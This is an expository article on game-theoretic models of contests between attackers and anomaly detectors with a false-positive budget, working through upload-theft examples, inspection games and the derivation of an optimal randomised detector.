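# Classification games between an attacker and an anomaly detector with a false-positive budget

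## Anomaly detectors, false alarms and zero-sum games

A classification game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who chooses a rule for telling attacks from ordinary activity, and an attacker, who chooses an action for the rule to classify. Spam filters, bank fraud checks and network monitoring systems operate in such contests because spammers, fraudsters and intruders change their behaviour once a filter starts to catch them. Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions, lets the defender account for this reaction when choosing a rule. Nearly all events are harmless, and the defender can usually send only a small share of them to inspection by mistake.

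### Unusual uploads

Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual as suspect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts it with signature detection, where the defender specifies in advance what an attack looks like. Signature detection finds known attacks but tends to miss new ones. An anomaly detector may find new attacks too, but it also flags harmless events that are unusual.

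*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case. An intruder controls somebody's computer and wants to get a 100 MB file out of it as quickly as possible. To hide the transfer, the intruder uploads the file through the owner's Dropbox folder. The owner rarely uploads anything and never anything large. A monitoring system totals the uploads each hour and looks for unusual totals. Sending the whole file in one hour would stand out, so the intruder can make each total look ordinary only by sending small portions, which takes much longer.

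Call each hourly total an event and write it f. Ordinary users produce events according to a probability distribution P, the benign distribution, and they do not react to the detector. Suppose, with invented figures, that past records from many computers look like this:

| Upload total in one hour | Share of benign events | Share of past thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 10 MB) | 97% | 10% |
| Medium (10 to 100 MB) | 2% | 30% |
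| Large (over 100 MB) | 1% | 60% |

A detector is a rule c that flags each event f for inspection with probability c(f). The simplest detectors use only the probabilities 0 and 1, so they either flag an event or let it pass. The false-positive rate is the probability that the detector flags a benign event drawn from P. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacks that it flags. A detector that flags only large uploads has a false-positive rate of 1% and, against thieves who behave like past ones, a true-positive rate of 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 10 MB raises these rates to 3% and 90%.

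The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A defender can get rates between those of two cut-offs by making part of the decision at random. Flagging all large uploads and a random half of the medium ones gives a false-positive rate of 2% and a true-positive rate of 75%, exactly midway between the two detectors above. Axelsson used randomised detectors only as a baseline, since a new detector whose point falls below the straight line between two old ones does worse than choosing randomly between them. Randomising has a more important use against an attacker who adapts.

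### Why false alarms dominate

When attacks are rare, even a false-positive rate of one or two per cent makes almost all alerts false. On a network with 100,000 benign events and 10 attacks a day, a detector that catches every attack at a false-positive rate of 1.5% raises 1,500 false alarms and 10 true ones. Only 0.66% of the alerts are real, and an analyst has to work through 150 false alarms for every attack. A higher detection rate cannot help, since the detector already catches every attack. Halving the false-positive rate leaves 760 alerts, of which 1.3% are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 10 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

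People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson worked out the consequences for a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the detector catches both intrusions and its false-positive rate is one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share is still 58%. But a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected that the security officer would have stopped paying attention at that rate.

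The frequencies in this calculation were his own estimates, and he had to rely on studies of power stations and paper mills for operators' tolerance of false alarms, since nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The conclusion hardly depends on either. As long as benign events outnumber attacks by thousands to one, the false-positive rate mainly determines how likely an alert is to be a real attack. The anomaly detectors in the few published tests he compared had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

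Defenders therefore often start with a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate φ they may incur, and look for the detector that stops the most attacks within it.

### The best test against a known attack

Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved one version of this problem in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They proposed judging a test as a rule of behaviour, which need not reveal whether any single hypothesis is true but keeps the rate of mistakes low over many cases. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis (here, flag a benign event) or accept a false one (let an attack pass). They capped the rate of the first error and then made the second as rare as possible.

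When the probabilities of events under attack and under benign use are both known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a test that catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false-positive rate. The test computes each event's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under attack divided by its probability under benign use. It flags the events with the highest ratios first and continues until it reaches the false-positive budget. If flagging every event with the next ratio would exceed the budget, it flags a random portion of them.

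In the upload table, the ratios are 60 for large totals, 15 for medium and about 0.1 for small. With a budget of 1%, the best test flags the large totals and catches 60% of thefts. Flagging half of the medium totals instead would use the same 1% but catch only 15%.

Applying the lemma requires the right-hand column of the table, and a thief who knows the test can change that column. If the detector flags only large uploads, the thief sends medium ones and always gets through, so the 60% applies only to thieves who have not seen the detector. Suppose the defender then collects new records, in which every theft is medium-sized, and applies the lemma again. The best test within the 1% budget now flags half of the medium uploads and no large ones, so the thief goes back to large uploads and again always gets through.

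Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, attribute the problem to an assumption behind most classification methods, that the process generating the data does not depend on the classifier. Their games still use likelihood ratios, but the attack distribution in the ratio has to be derived by analyzing the game because past records cannot supply it.

An anomaly detector that knows only P, and flags whatever is rare under it, avoids the stale records. But Petrova and colleagues point out that attackers want both to escape detection and to get what they came for, and that standard anomaly detection leaves out the second aim. Flagging a rare event that would gain a thief nothing uses up budget that the defender could have used to flag an event a thief could profit from.

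### A game with two choices on each side

A much smaller contest shows how game theory breaks the cycle. An analyst has time each night to inspect either all large uploads or all medium ones. A thief can send out a whole database in a large upload, worth 3 to the thief, or a customer list in a medium one, worth 1. If the analyst looks at the right category, the thief gets nothing. The table gives the thief's payoff, the number that measures how good an outcome is for a player:

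| | Thief sends large | Thief sends medium |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst inspects large | 0 | 1 |
| Analyst inspects medium | 3 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum because whatever the thief gains, the analyst loses, so one table gives the results for both. Each row or column is a pure strategy, a definite choice of one action. A best response is the choice that gives a player the best result against a particular choice by the opponent. No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game. If the analyst always inspects large uploads, the thief's best response is to send medium ones. The analyst's best response is then to inspect medium uploads, so the thief returns to large ones and the analyst has to follow.

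A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. Let the analyst inspect large uploads with probability x and medium ones otherwise. A large upload then earns the thief 3(1 − x) on average, and a medium one earns x. The thief, who may know x but not tonight's draw, takes whichever is greater. Raising x makes large uploads less attractive and medium ones more so, and the analyst does best where the two are equal:

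3(1 − x) = x, so x = 3/4, and the thief expects 3/4 either way.

The exploitability of a defender's strategy is the payoff of an attacker who best responds to it. Always inspecting large uploads has an exploitability of 1, and always inspecting medium ones has an exploitability of 3. The mixture lowers this to 0.75 with no extra inspections. The thief can also guarantee an expected payoff of 0.75 by sending the large upload with probability 1/4. This yields 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 if the analyst inspects medium uploads and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 if the analyst inspects large ones. Since the analyst can hold the thief to 0.75 and the thief can guarantee it, 0.75 is the value of the game, V. The thief sends the large upload only a quarter of the time because the analyst inspects large uploads so often.

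If both prizes were worth 2, each player would choose each action half the time and the value would be 1. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) solve a game with those payoffs in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*. They also cite Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies, once players may mix. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, explains that a player mixes to be unpredictable and to leave the opponent indifferent between the remaining options.

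The analyst's rule of inspecting one category a night is a crude substitute for a false-positive budget. In the earlier table, inspecting medium uploads disturbs twice as many ordinary users as inspecting large ones, and a proper model has to count those extra false positives against the budget.

### From spam filters to full games

The study of classification as a game largely goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which used spam as its test case. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence for and against spam word by word. The spammer's payoff rose by 20 for each message that got through and fell with every change to a message. In the simplest scenario the spammer could only add words, losing 1 for each, and chose those most typical of legitimate mail. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the ordinary filter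 missed 94 spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter computed which original messages the spammer would have disguised as the one received, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter had blocked two.

That recovery depended on the new filter having the spammer's exact costs and on the spammer still believing that the old filter was in place. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play more rounds in this scenario, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and after a round of disuse they no longer signalled spam. The upload thief alternates between large and medium files for the same reason.

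The researchers knew that an equilibrium would be the natural solution, but they left open whether one exists in general and what form it takes, partly because the problem is so large. With only ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible messages, and a filter can block or pass each one, so there are 2^1,024 possible filters. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* addressed a different weakness, the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. It studied how an attacker can learn enough about a filter by probing it.

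Later games let both sides adapt fully. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, noted that each player adapts only once in the 2004 work. They let the defender choose any classifier, computed the equilibria, and found that the defender must randomise. They also noted a similarity to the older inspection games between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The number of possible classifiers is enormous, but the payoffs depend only on how likely each event is to set off an alarm. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, explain that an alarm probability c(f) for each event can therefore replace a probability for each classifier, so ten features require 1,024 numbers. Both models penalise the defender for each false alarm and let the defender decide how many to accept,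 whereas Petrova and colleagues impose the budget φ as a hard limit.

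## The players, their payoffs and the false-positive budget

In the game of Petrova and colleagues, an event f is a list of measurements, called features. The features of an upload might be its size and the time of day. The event space contains every event that could occur. The defender picks a detector c from those the budget φ allows, and the attacker, who can see c, picks one event from the space.

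The reward R(f) is what the attacker gains if f passes without inspection. It is never negative and need not depend on every feature. Petrova and colleagues ran one experiment on stolen data hidden in DNS queries, the requests that computers send to look up internet addresses. Their detector measured the total length of a group of queries, their total entropy (how irregular the text is) and the number of special symbols. They set the reward to length times entropy, which roughly tracks how much data the thief gets out, so the number of special symbols did not affect it.

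If the attacker chooses f, the defender inspects it with probability c(f), and the attacker then gets nothing. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

u(c, f) = (1 − c(f)) R(f).

An upload worth 10 that faces inspection 30% of the time is worth 7 on average. The game is zero-sum. The false-positive rate under the benign distribution P is Σ P(f) c(f), summed over the whole event space. The defender's problem is to

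minimise, over all detectors c, the largest value of (1 − c(f)) R(f) that any event f offers,

subject to Σ P(f) c(f) ≤ φ.

The largest value in the first line is the exploitability of c, and the lowest exploitability within the budget is the value of the game, V. Petrova and colleagues also specify what the defender sees when the attacker acts. In the simplest case, the defender sees exactly the event the attacker chose. If the computer's owner is uploading files at the same time and the defender sees only the total, the problem is harder and needs other methods.

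### Four sizes of upload

A new version of the upload example has four events and again uses invented figures. The thief's reward is the number of gigabytes stolen, and the defender's budget φ is 1.5%.

| Upload size | Share of benign events, P(f) | Reward, R(f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 90% | 1 |
| 2 GB | 7% | 2 |
| 5 GB | 2% | 5 |
| 10 GB | 1% | 10 |

Some detectors that the defender might consider are:

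| Detector | False-positive rate | Thief's best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 10 GB | 10 |
| Flags 1.5% of all uploads, whatever their size | 1.5% | 10 GB | 9.85 |
| Flags every 10 GB upload | 1% | 5 GB | 5 |
| Flags every 10 GB upload and a quarter of 5 GB uploads | 1.5% | 5 GB | 3.75 |
| Flags every 5 GB and 10 GB upload | 3% | 2 GB | 2 |

The last detector exceeds the budget. The second uses the whole budget but achieves almost nothing, because 90% of its false positives are 1 GB uploads, which the thief has little reason to send. The fourth is the best permitted detector in the table, though dividing the same 1.5% better would limit the thief to 3.

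False positives appear only in the constraint, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% counts as no worse than one with a rate of 0.5%. The defender gains nothing by leaving part of the budget unused.

### What the assumptions mean

Both players know P exactly. In practice the defender has to estimate it from records, and a detector that fits the records too closely will exceed its false-positive budget on new events. Suppose the defender has records of only 100 benign uploads. The chance that none of them is 10 GB is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, the defender would believe that flagging 10 GB uploads causes no false positives, use the full 1.5% budget to flag smaller ones as well, and end up with a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

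Šilhavý (2019), in *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, a master's thesis at the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes a method that takes this error to the extreme. It finds the exact solution for a sample of benign events but assumes that flagging any event outside the sample causes no false positives, and Šilhavý considered it unusable on real problems for that reason. Petrova and colleagues smoothed the benign data for one of their two methods, so that events similar to recorded ones also counted as benign. On artificial data with a budget of 5% and visible attacks, both methods had average false-positive rates between 4.7% and 5.1% on events outside the training data.

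The records may also contain unnoticed attacks. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, consider this harmless because nearly all alerts in real systems are false. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, add that manipulating the records would cost an attacker far more than a few undetected attacks could bring in. That is plausible for a hospital employee who wants to read a neighbour's file, but less so for a thief who controls many computers and can wait. If such a thief slowly raised the recorded share of 10 GB uploads from 1% to 3%, flagging all of them would appear to use twice the defender's budget.

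In the model, benign users do not react to the detector. Real users might split their files or switch to another service once inspections become a nuisance, which would change P. The model also does not account for how inspections are distributed among users, since the false-positive rate is an average over all benign events. Under the third detector in the table, a video editor who sends a 10 GB file every day would be inspected every day, although the false-positive rate is only 1%.

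In the model of Petrova and colleagues, the attacker gets nothing from an event that the defender inspects. This suits an email filter, since a spammer gains nothing from a message that nobody sees, but it does not suit cases where detection comes late. Dritsoula and colleagues give the examples of fake news, which has already spread by the time anybody identifies it, and malicious apps, which earn money until the app store removes them. In their model, the attacker always keeps the reward R(f) but loses a fixed amount when caught, mainly from lost future opportunities. If that loss is 4, an attack worth 10 with a 50% chance of detection has an expected payoff of 8, compared with 5 in the model of Petrova and colleagues.

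Their attacker also faces no punishment, so attacking is never worse than not attacking. Yan and colleagues include a penalty for getting caught, a cost of carrying out the attack and the option not to attack. With a penalty of 20 and no other cost, a thief who sends 5 GB against a 25% chance of inspection expects a payoff of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.25 and would do better not to attack. A defender who can impose penalties may therefore need far fewer inspections, and a game without penalties cannot represent deterrence.

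Finally, the attacker knows c but not the outcome of the random draw. Tong and colleagues defend a similar assumption by arguing that, in a zero-sum game, an attacker who knows less can only do worse. A defender's guarantee against the informed attacker therefore also holds against less informed ones. The guarantee depends on keeping the random draw secret. If a thief could predict that the defender would skip the next 5 GB upload, the 25% chance of inspection would offer no protection.

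### Why a cost per false alarm complicates the game

Penalizing the defender for each false alarm is a more obvious approach than setting a hard limit, and Šilhavý's thesis begins this way. In one of his examples, the thief can send anything from 0 to 10 GB and the defender picks a cut-off. There are two benign uploads, of 3 GB and 5 GB, and the defender loses 1 for each one flagged.

Suppose the thief sends 2 GB. With a cut-off of 6 GB, the thief gains 2 and the defender loses 2. With a cut-off of 4 GB, the thief still gains 2, but the defender also flags the benign 5 GB upload and loses 3. The payoffs no longer add to zero, because the false alarm hurts the defender without helping the thief.

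Šilhavý wanted a zero-sum game because zero-sum games are much easier to solve. A computer can efficiently find the equilibrium of a zero-sum game with finitely many actions by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For games in general, the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

With a charge for false alarms, the payoffs no longer add up to zero, but the game does not become much harder to solve. Dritsoula and colleagues, who include such a charge, show that their game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, because the charge depends only on the detector, which the attacker does not control. If the attacker received a bonus equal to the defender's charge, the payoffs would add up to zero again. The bonus would be the same for every upload, so the attacker would rank the uploads exactly as before. Both players'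 best responses, and therefore the equilibria, would stay the same.

Setting the charge is harder. If q is the probability that an event comes from an attacker, there are (1 − q)/q benign events for every attack, so Dritsoula and colleagues multiply the loss from one false alarm by this number. Suppose an unnecessary inspection is as bad for the defender as losing 0.001 GB. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a false-positive rate of 1.5% is equivalent to losing about 0.15 GB per attack. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, the same rate is equivalent to losing 1.5 GB per attack, and the defender should flag far fewer events. Few organisations know how often they are attacked to within a factor of ten. A budget φ can be set without this estimate, but a sensible choice depends on the same facts.

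### Three ways to limit false positives

Šilhavý considered three ways to turn the problem into a zero-sum or nearly zero-sum game: capping the false-positive rate of every detector, capping the average rate of a random mixture of detectors, and adding a penalty for false alarms.

The defender may choose at random among detectors, but each one must stay within the false-positive cap. In the upload example, suppose each detector must flag either all uploads of a given size or none. Only the detector that flags nothing and the one that flags every 10 GB upload stay within 1.5%, so the thief can always send 5 GB without being flagged. Šilhavý decided against this form because few methods for training detectors can enforce such a cap, and the most popular ones generally cannot.

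A cap on the average false-positive rate lets the defender use a detector with many false positives if it does so rarely enough. The defender could flag all 5 GB and 10 GB uploads a quarter of the time, at a false-positive rate of 3%, and only the 10 GB uploads the rest of the time, at 1%. The average is 1.5%, and the thief's best payoff falls from 5 to 3.75. This mixture is the same as the fourth detector in the table. Any mixture of detectors can be replaced by inspection probabilities, so a cap on the average is the same budget as the φ of Petrova and colleagues.

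How often the defender makes the random draw matters to the people who do the inspections. With 100,000 benign uploads a day, drawing a detector each morning would produce 3,000 false alarms on a quarter of days and 1,000 on the others. Drawing one for each 5 GB upload would produce about 1,500 every day. Both approaches satisfy the same budget and are equally exploitable by a thief who sends a single upload without knowing the draw.

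Šilhavý chose the cap on the average because it works with common types of detector, such as decision trees and neural networks. His algorithm starts with a small game with only a few detectors and attacks, solves it, adds each player's best response to the solution and repeats. He found that the small game has to include a detector that flags nothing, because otherwise every available mixture might exceed the cap and the game would have no solution. He also found that ordinary training methods may not produce the most useful detector to add, because they look for the one that best separates attacks from benign events. A slightly less accurate detector with far fewer false positives can improve the mixture more.

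If false alarms carry a penalty, the defender minimises the thief's payoff plus the penalty times the false-positive rate. Šilhavý rejected this option because the right penalty is hard to guess without tests. The upload example shows how hard it can be. Flagging half of the 10 GB uploads uses the first half a percentage point of false positives and lowers the thief's best payoff from 10 to 5 GB, a reduction of 10 GB per percentage point. From there up to a rate of 2%, each percentage point lowers the payoff by 2 GB. Beyond 2%, the defender must also flag the much more common 2 GB uploads, and each percentage point lowers the payoff by only 0.25 GB.

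A defender who treats one percentage point of false positives as equivalent to 3 GB will therefore stop at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while one who treats it as equivalent to 1 GB will go on to 2%. At exactly 2 GB, every rate between 0.5% and 2% is equally good. No exchange rate makes the defender prefer 1.5% to all other rates.

Petrova and colleagues found a way around this when training a neural network as a detector. They raised the penalty on false positives while the false-positive rate was above φ and lowered it while the rate was below, which produced detectors on both sides of the budget. They then mixed two of these detectors to hit φ. They proved that a mixture's false-positive rate is the weighted average of the two rates, and that its exploitability is at most the weighted average of the two exploitabilities. In the upload example, the best detector at 0.5% has an exploitability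 of 5 and the best one at 2% has an exploitability of 2. Using the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time gives a rate of 1.5% and an exploitability of at most 3.

### Inspection games

Game theorists studied limited inspections long before the problem arose in computer security. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control treaties that would require verification. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side may tamper with the collection from which the inspector samples. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe this as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

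In Dresher's game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the opponent can count them. For example, suppose the inspector has one inspection for two nights, and the smuggler gains 1 by getting through, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 by staying at home. The inspector works the first night with probability x. Smuggling on the first night has an expected payoff of (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x. A smuggler who waits sees whether the inspection has been used and smuggles on the second night only if it has, for an expected payoff of x. The inspector does best by making the two payoffs equal, with x = 1/3, which gives the smuggler an expected payoff of 1/3. The inspector works the second night more often because inspecting on the first leaves the second unguarded.

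In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) dropped the assumption that one side's gain is always the other side's loss and let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The thief who knows c is in a similar position to the smuggler who has heard this announcement.

These inspectors had a limited number of visits. The false-positive budget came from a related problem, in which the inspector sees everything but cannot measure it precisely. A nuclear plant records how much material enters and leaves, and at the end of each period an inspector compares the amount that should be there with the amount measured. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, because of measurement errors. The inspector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold, which determines the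 probability α of a false alarm.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.64 standard deviations gives an α of 5%. Somebody who diverts an amount equal to two standard deviations then has a 64% chance of getting caught. Lowering α to 1% raises the threshold to 2.33 standard deviations, and the chance of catching the same diversion falls to 37%.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, analysed a plant operator who can spread a diversion over several periods. They split the problem into two games. In the inner game, the inspector may use any test with a false-alarm probability of at most a given α, and the operator chooses how much to divert in each period. This game is zero-sum, with the probability of detection as the payoff. The outer game is not zero-sum, and it determines α and how likely the operator is to divert anything.

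The inner game is very close to the one that Petrova and colleagues study, and differs mainly in the rewards. Avenhaus and Zamir assumed that the operator needs a certain critical mass, so diverting less is worthless and diverting more brings no extra benefit. All the operator's diversion plans are therefore worth the same if they succeed, and only the chance of detection matters. The upload thief, by contrast, has to weigh the chance of detection against the size of the reward.

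Petrova and colleagues have no outer game, and φ comes from outside the model. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows how an inspector could derive it. A state that has signed a treaty gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. A false alarm also costs the state something, f in his notation (not to be confused with an event), as well as costing the inspector. If β is the probability that a violation escapes detection, the state prefers to comply when

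−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ.

The left side is the expected loss from false accusations for a state that complies. The right side is the expected payoff of a state that cheats. Raising α lowers β, so the inspector can announce the lowest α at which cheating is no better than complying. If b equals d and false accusations do the state very little harm, this happens once the chance of detection reaches about one half. For a diversion of two standard deviations, that requires a false-alarm probability of about 2.3%.

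This calculation rarely applies to anomaly detectors, because the people who suffer the false positives are mostly not the people who might attack. In a treaty, a single state decides whether to comply and suffers false alarms whether or not it does. The calculation also requires knowing what a violation is worth to the state and how much a detected violation would hurt it.

### A rate and a queue

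*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats statistical tests with false alarms and the strategic use of scarce inspections as two aspects of its subject. Anomaly detection involves both. Petrova and colleagues introduce φ by saying that the defender has limited inspection capacity, but φ is a share of benign events and capacity is a number of inspections, so the two correspond only while the number of events stays the same.

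On 100,000 benign uploads a day, the detector that flags every 10 GB upload and a quarter of the 5 GB ones raises 1,500 false alarms, which is as many as the team can inspect. If traffic doubles, the false-positive rate stays at 1.5% but false alarms rise to 3,000. A team that inspects a random half of the alarms will miss half of the 10 GB thefts. The thief then switches from 5 GB to 10 GB, and the expected payoff rises from 3.75 to 5.

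Alert-prioritisation games model the defender's limited capacity directly. They take a detector's alerts as given, and the defender chooses which to inspect. In the game of Yan and colleagues, an auditor has a fixed budget of working time and chooses a random order for going through the types of alert, with a time limit for each type. Potential violators know this policy and decide whose record to open, if any.

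Tong and colleagues extend the game over multiple periods and let the attacker strike repeatedly. In each period, the attacker sees the new benign alerts and the backlog before launching a set of attacks, whose alerts join the same pool. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting and picks some to inspect. An attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of its alerts in that period. Tong and colleagues warn against always inspecting alerts in a fixed order of suspicion, because an attacker can then choose attacks whose alerts rank too low to be inspected.

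This more realistic model is harder to solve. When the budget is an average rate, flagging one event more often uses up a fixed amount of it, whatever else happens that day. When alerts wait in a queue, the chance that one gets inspected depends on how many others are waiting. Yan and colleagues proved that their auditing problem is NP-hard even if the order of alert types is fixed in advance, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. They therefore rely on approximations, as do Tong and colleagues.

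### Flooding the queue

When an auditor can inspect only a limited number of alerts, the attacker can also raise many harmless alerts and hide the real attack among them. If the auditor has time for 100 alerts a day and 1,000 benign alerts of a certain type arrive, a real attack of that type has about a 10% chance of being inspected. If the attacker can add 1,000 decoys, the chance falls to about 5%.

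Neither Petrova and colleagues' φ nor Yan and colleagues' model accounts for this. The false-positive rate is an average over benign events, so an attacker's decoys do not count towards it, and a detector can stay within φ while the queue grows without limit. Each attacker in the game also produces only one event. Yan and colleagues calculate the chance of inspection by dividing inspections by benign alerts, assuming that attacks cause a negligible share of alerts. In the example, their formula would still give 10%. Their assumption is reasonable for hospital staff who each open at most one forbidden record, but a flood of decoys violates it.

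Tong and colleagues allow for many attacks at once, since the attacker's alerts join the pool. Each attack uses some of the attacker's resources, and the total used per period may not exceed a fixed budget. They acknowledge that this budget is difficult to estimate, but in their tests on intrusion and fraud detection, the defender's policy still performed well when the estimate was wrong. This result covers attackers with somewhat more resources than expected, but it is less reassuring if decoys use almost no resources.

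The defender can also combine related alerts before deciding which to inspect, as Tong and colleagues recommend. A thousand decoys from one computer might then shrink to a single entry, though they note that combining too many alerts would discard real attacks. The auditing policy of Yan and colleagues limits the time spent on each type of alert, so a flood of one type would still leave the auditor time for the others. Real attacks of the flooded type would still be harder to find.

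### How large a workable budget is

Yan and colleagues give figures from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On a working day in the period they studied, people opened records in its electronic medical record system about 1.8 million times. Rules for suspicious access, such as a member of staff looking at a colleague's file, raised more than 30,000 alerts, about 1.7% of all accesses. Since actual violations were few, this is also roughly the false-positive rate.

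The privacy officials could not come close to checking 30,000 alerts a day, so 1.7% was far too high. Suppose they had time for 300 a day. The budget that matched their capacity would then have been 300 out of 1.8 million, or about 0.017%. Researchers often test their algorithms with much larger budgets. Petrova and colleagues used 5%, which would mean 90,000 alerts a day at this hospital, and Šilhavý used 1%, which would mean 18,000. The rate of one in 100,000 in Axelsson's scenario would mean 18.

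A large φ makes algorithms easier to compare, because measuring a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 takes many benign events. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 would contain a false positive only about one time in five. But a small budget also changes the outcome of the game. In the upload example, a φ of 0.017% would allow the defender to inspect only 1.7% of 10 GB uploads, and the thief would expect a payoff of 9.83 out of a possible 10.

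The same percentage can also mean different amounts of disruption, depending on what counts as an event. If each hour of uploads is one event, a computer produces 24 events a day. With a φ of 1.5% and independent false positives, its owner has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm each day. With one event per day, the chance is 1.5%. A defender who switches from hourly to daily totals can therefore keep φ the same and cut false alarms by a factor of 24, but may have to wait until the end of the day to notice a theft.

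## The optimal detector when the attacker's action is visible

The game has an exact solution when the defender sees the attacker's chosen event with no ordinary activity mixed in. The defender can then compute the reward R(f) of any incoming event and decide how often to inspect events with that reward. Petrova and colleagues, who build on an argument by Dritsoula and colleagues, start from the requirement that no event may give the attacker more than V.

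An event's expected payoff is (1 − c(f)) R(f), so the demand is

(1 − c(f)) R(f) ≤ V for every event f,

which is the same as

c(f) ≥ 1 − V/R(f).

If an event is worth V or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the defender need not inspect it at all. If it is worth more, any inspection beyond 1 − V/R(f) adds false positives without lowering the attacker's best payoff. The detector that holds the attacker to V with the fewest false positives is therefore

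c(f) = max(0, 1 − V/R(f)).

Every event worth more than V now gives the attacker an expected reward of exactly V. The defender inspects an event worth 2V half the time and an event worth 10V nine times in ten, and the inspection probability stays below 1 however large the reward.

The formula does not include the benign distribution P, which only determines how low the defender can push V. Two events with the same reward therefore get the same inspection probability, even if ordinary users produce one of them a thousand times less often. The defender estimates P and R from data and then calculates c. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* similarly recommends using learning to infer what attackers prefer, then setting randomised decisions that respect operational limits in a separate step.

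### Finding the value that uses up the budget

The false-positive rate of this detector is

Φ(V) = Σ P(f) max(0, 1 − V/R(f)).

As V rises, every inspection probability falls or stays at zero, so Φ falls too. At V = 0 the defender inspects every event with a positive reward, and when V equals the largest reward, the defender inspects nothing. If the budget φ allows the defender to inspect every event with a positive reward, the value of the game is 0. Otherwise, the value is the V at which Φ(V) = φ. No other detector within the budget can do better. To hold the attacker to a smaller amount W, a detector would have to inspect every event f with probability at least 1 − W/R(f), so its false-positive rate would be at least Φ(W), which is more than φ.

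Petrova and colleagues find V by bisection. They start with an interval that must contain V, from 0 to the largest reward, and compute the false-positive rate at its midpoint. If the rate exceeds φ, V must be higher, so they keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise they keep the lower half. For the four upload sizes and a budget of 1.5%, the search begins like this:

| Trial V | Inspected at 5 GB | Inspected at 10 GB | False-positive rate | Remaining interval |
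|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 0.50% | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 75% | 1.75% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | 25% | 62.5% | 1.13% | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | 37.5% | 68.8% | 1.44% | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | 43.8% | 71.9% | 1.59% | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

After 20 steps the interval is about 0.00001 GB wide. With only four events, algebra gives the answer directly. For V between 2 and 5, only the two largest sizes need inspection, so

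Φ(V) = 0.02 (1 − V/5) + 0.01 (1 − V/10) = 0.03 − 0.005V.

This equals 0.015 at V = 3. The defender inspects 40% of 5 GB uploads, 70% of 10 GB uploads and no smaller uploads. A thief expects 0.6 × 5 = 3 from a 5 GB upload, 0.3 × 10 = 3 from a 10 GB upload and 2 from a 2 GB upload.

The search only requires averaging one simple expression over benign events, so it works with any number of features, including continuous ones.

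### Where simpler detectors waste inspections

The best fixed threshold within the false-positive budget is 10 GB, which gives the thief 5 and leaves a third of the budget unused.

Many anomaly detectors score events by how unusual they are. In the upload example, flagging the rarest events first until the budget runs out means flagging all 10 GB uploads and a quarter of the 5 GB ones. This uses too much of the budget on 10 GB uploads, because the thief can upload 5 GB instead and get an expected payoff of 3.75. Reducing inspection at 10 GB from 100% to 70% frees 0.3 percentage points of false positives, which is enough to raise inspection at 5 GB from 25% to 40%. The thief's expected payoff is then 3 for either size.

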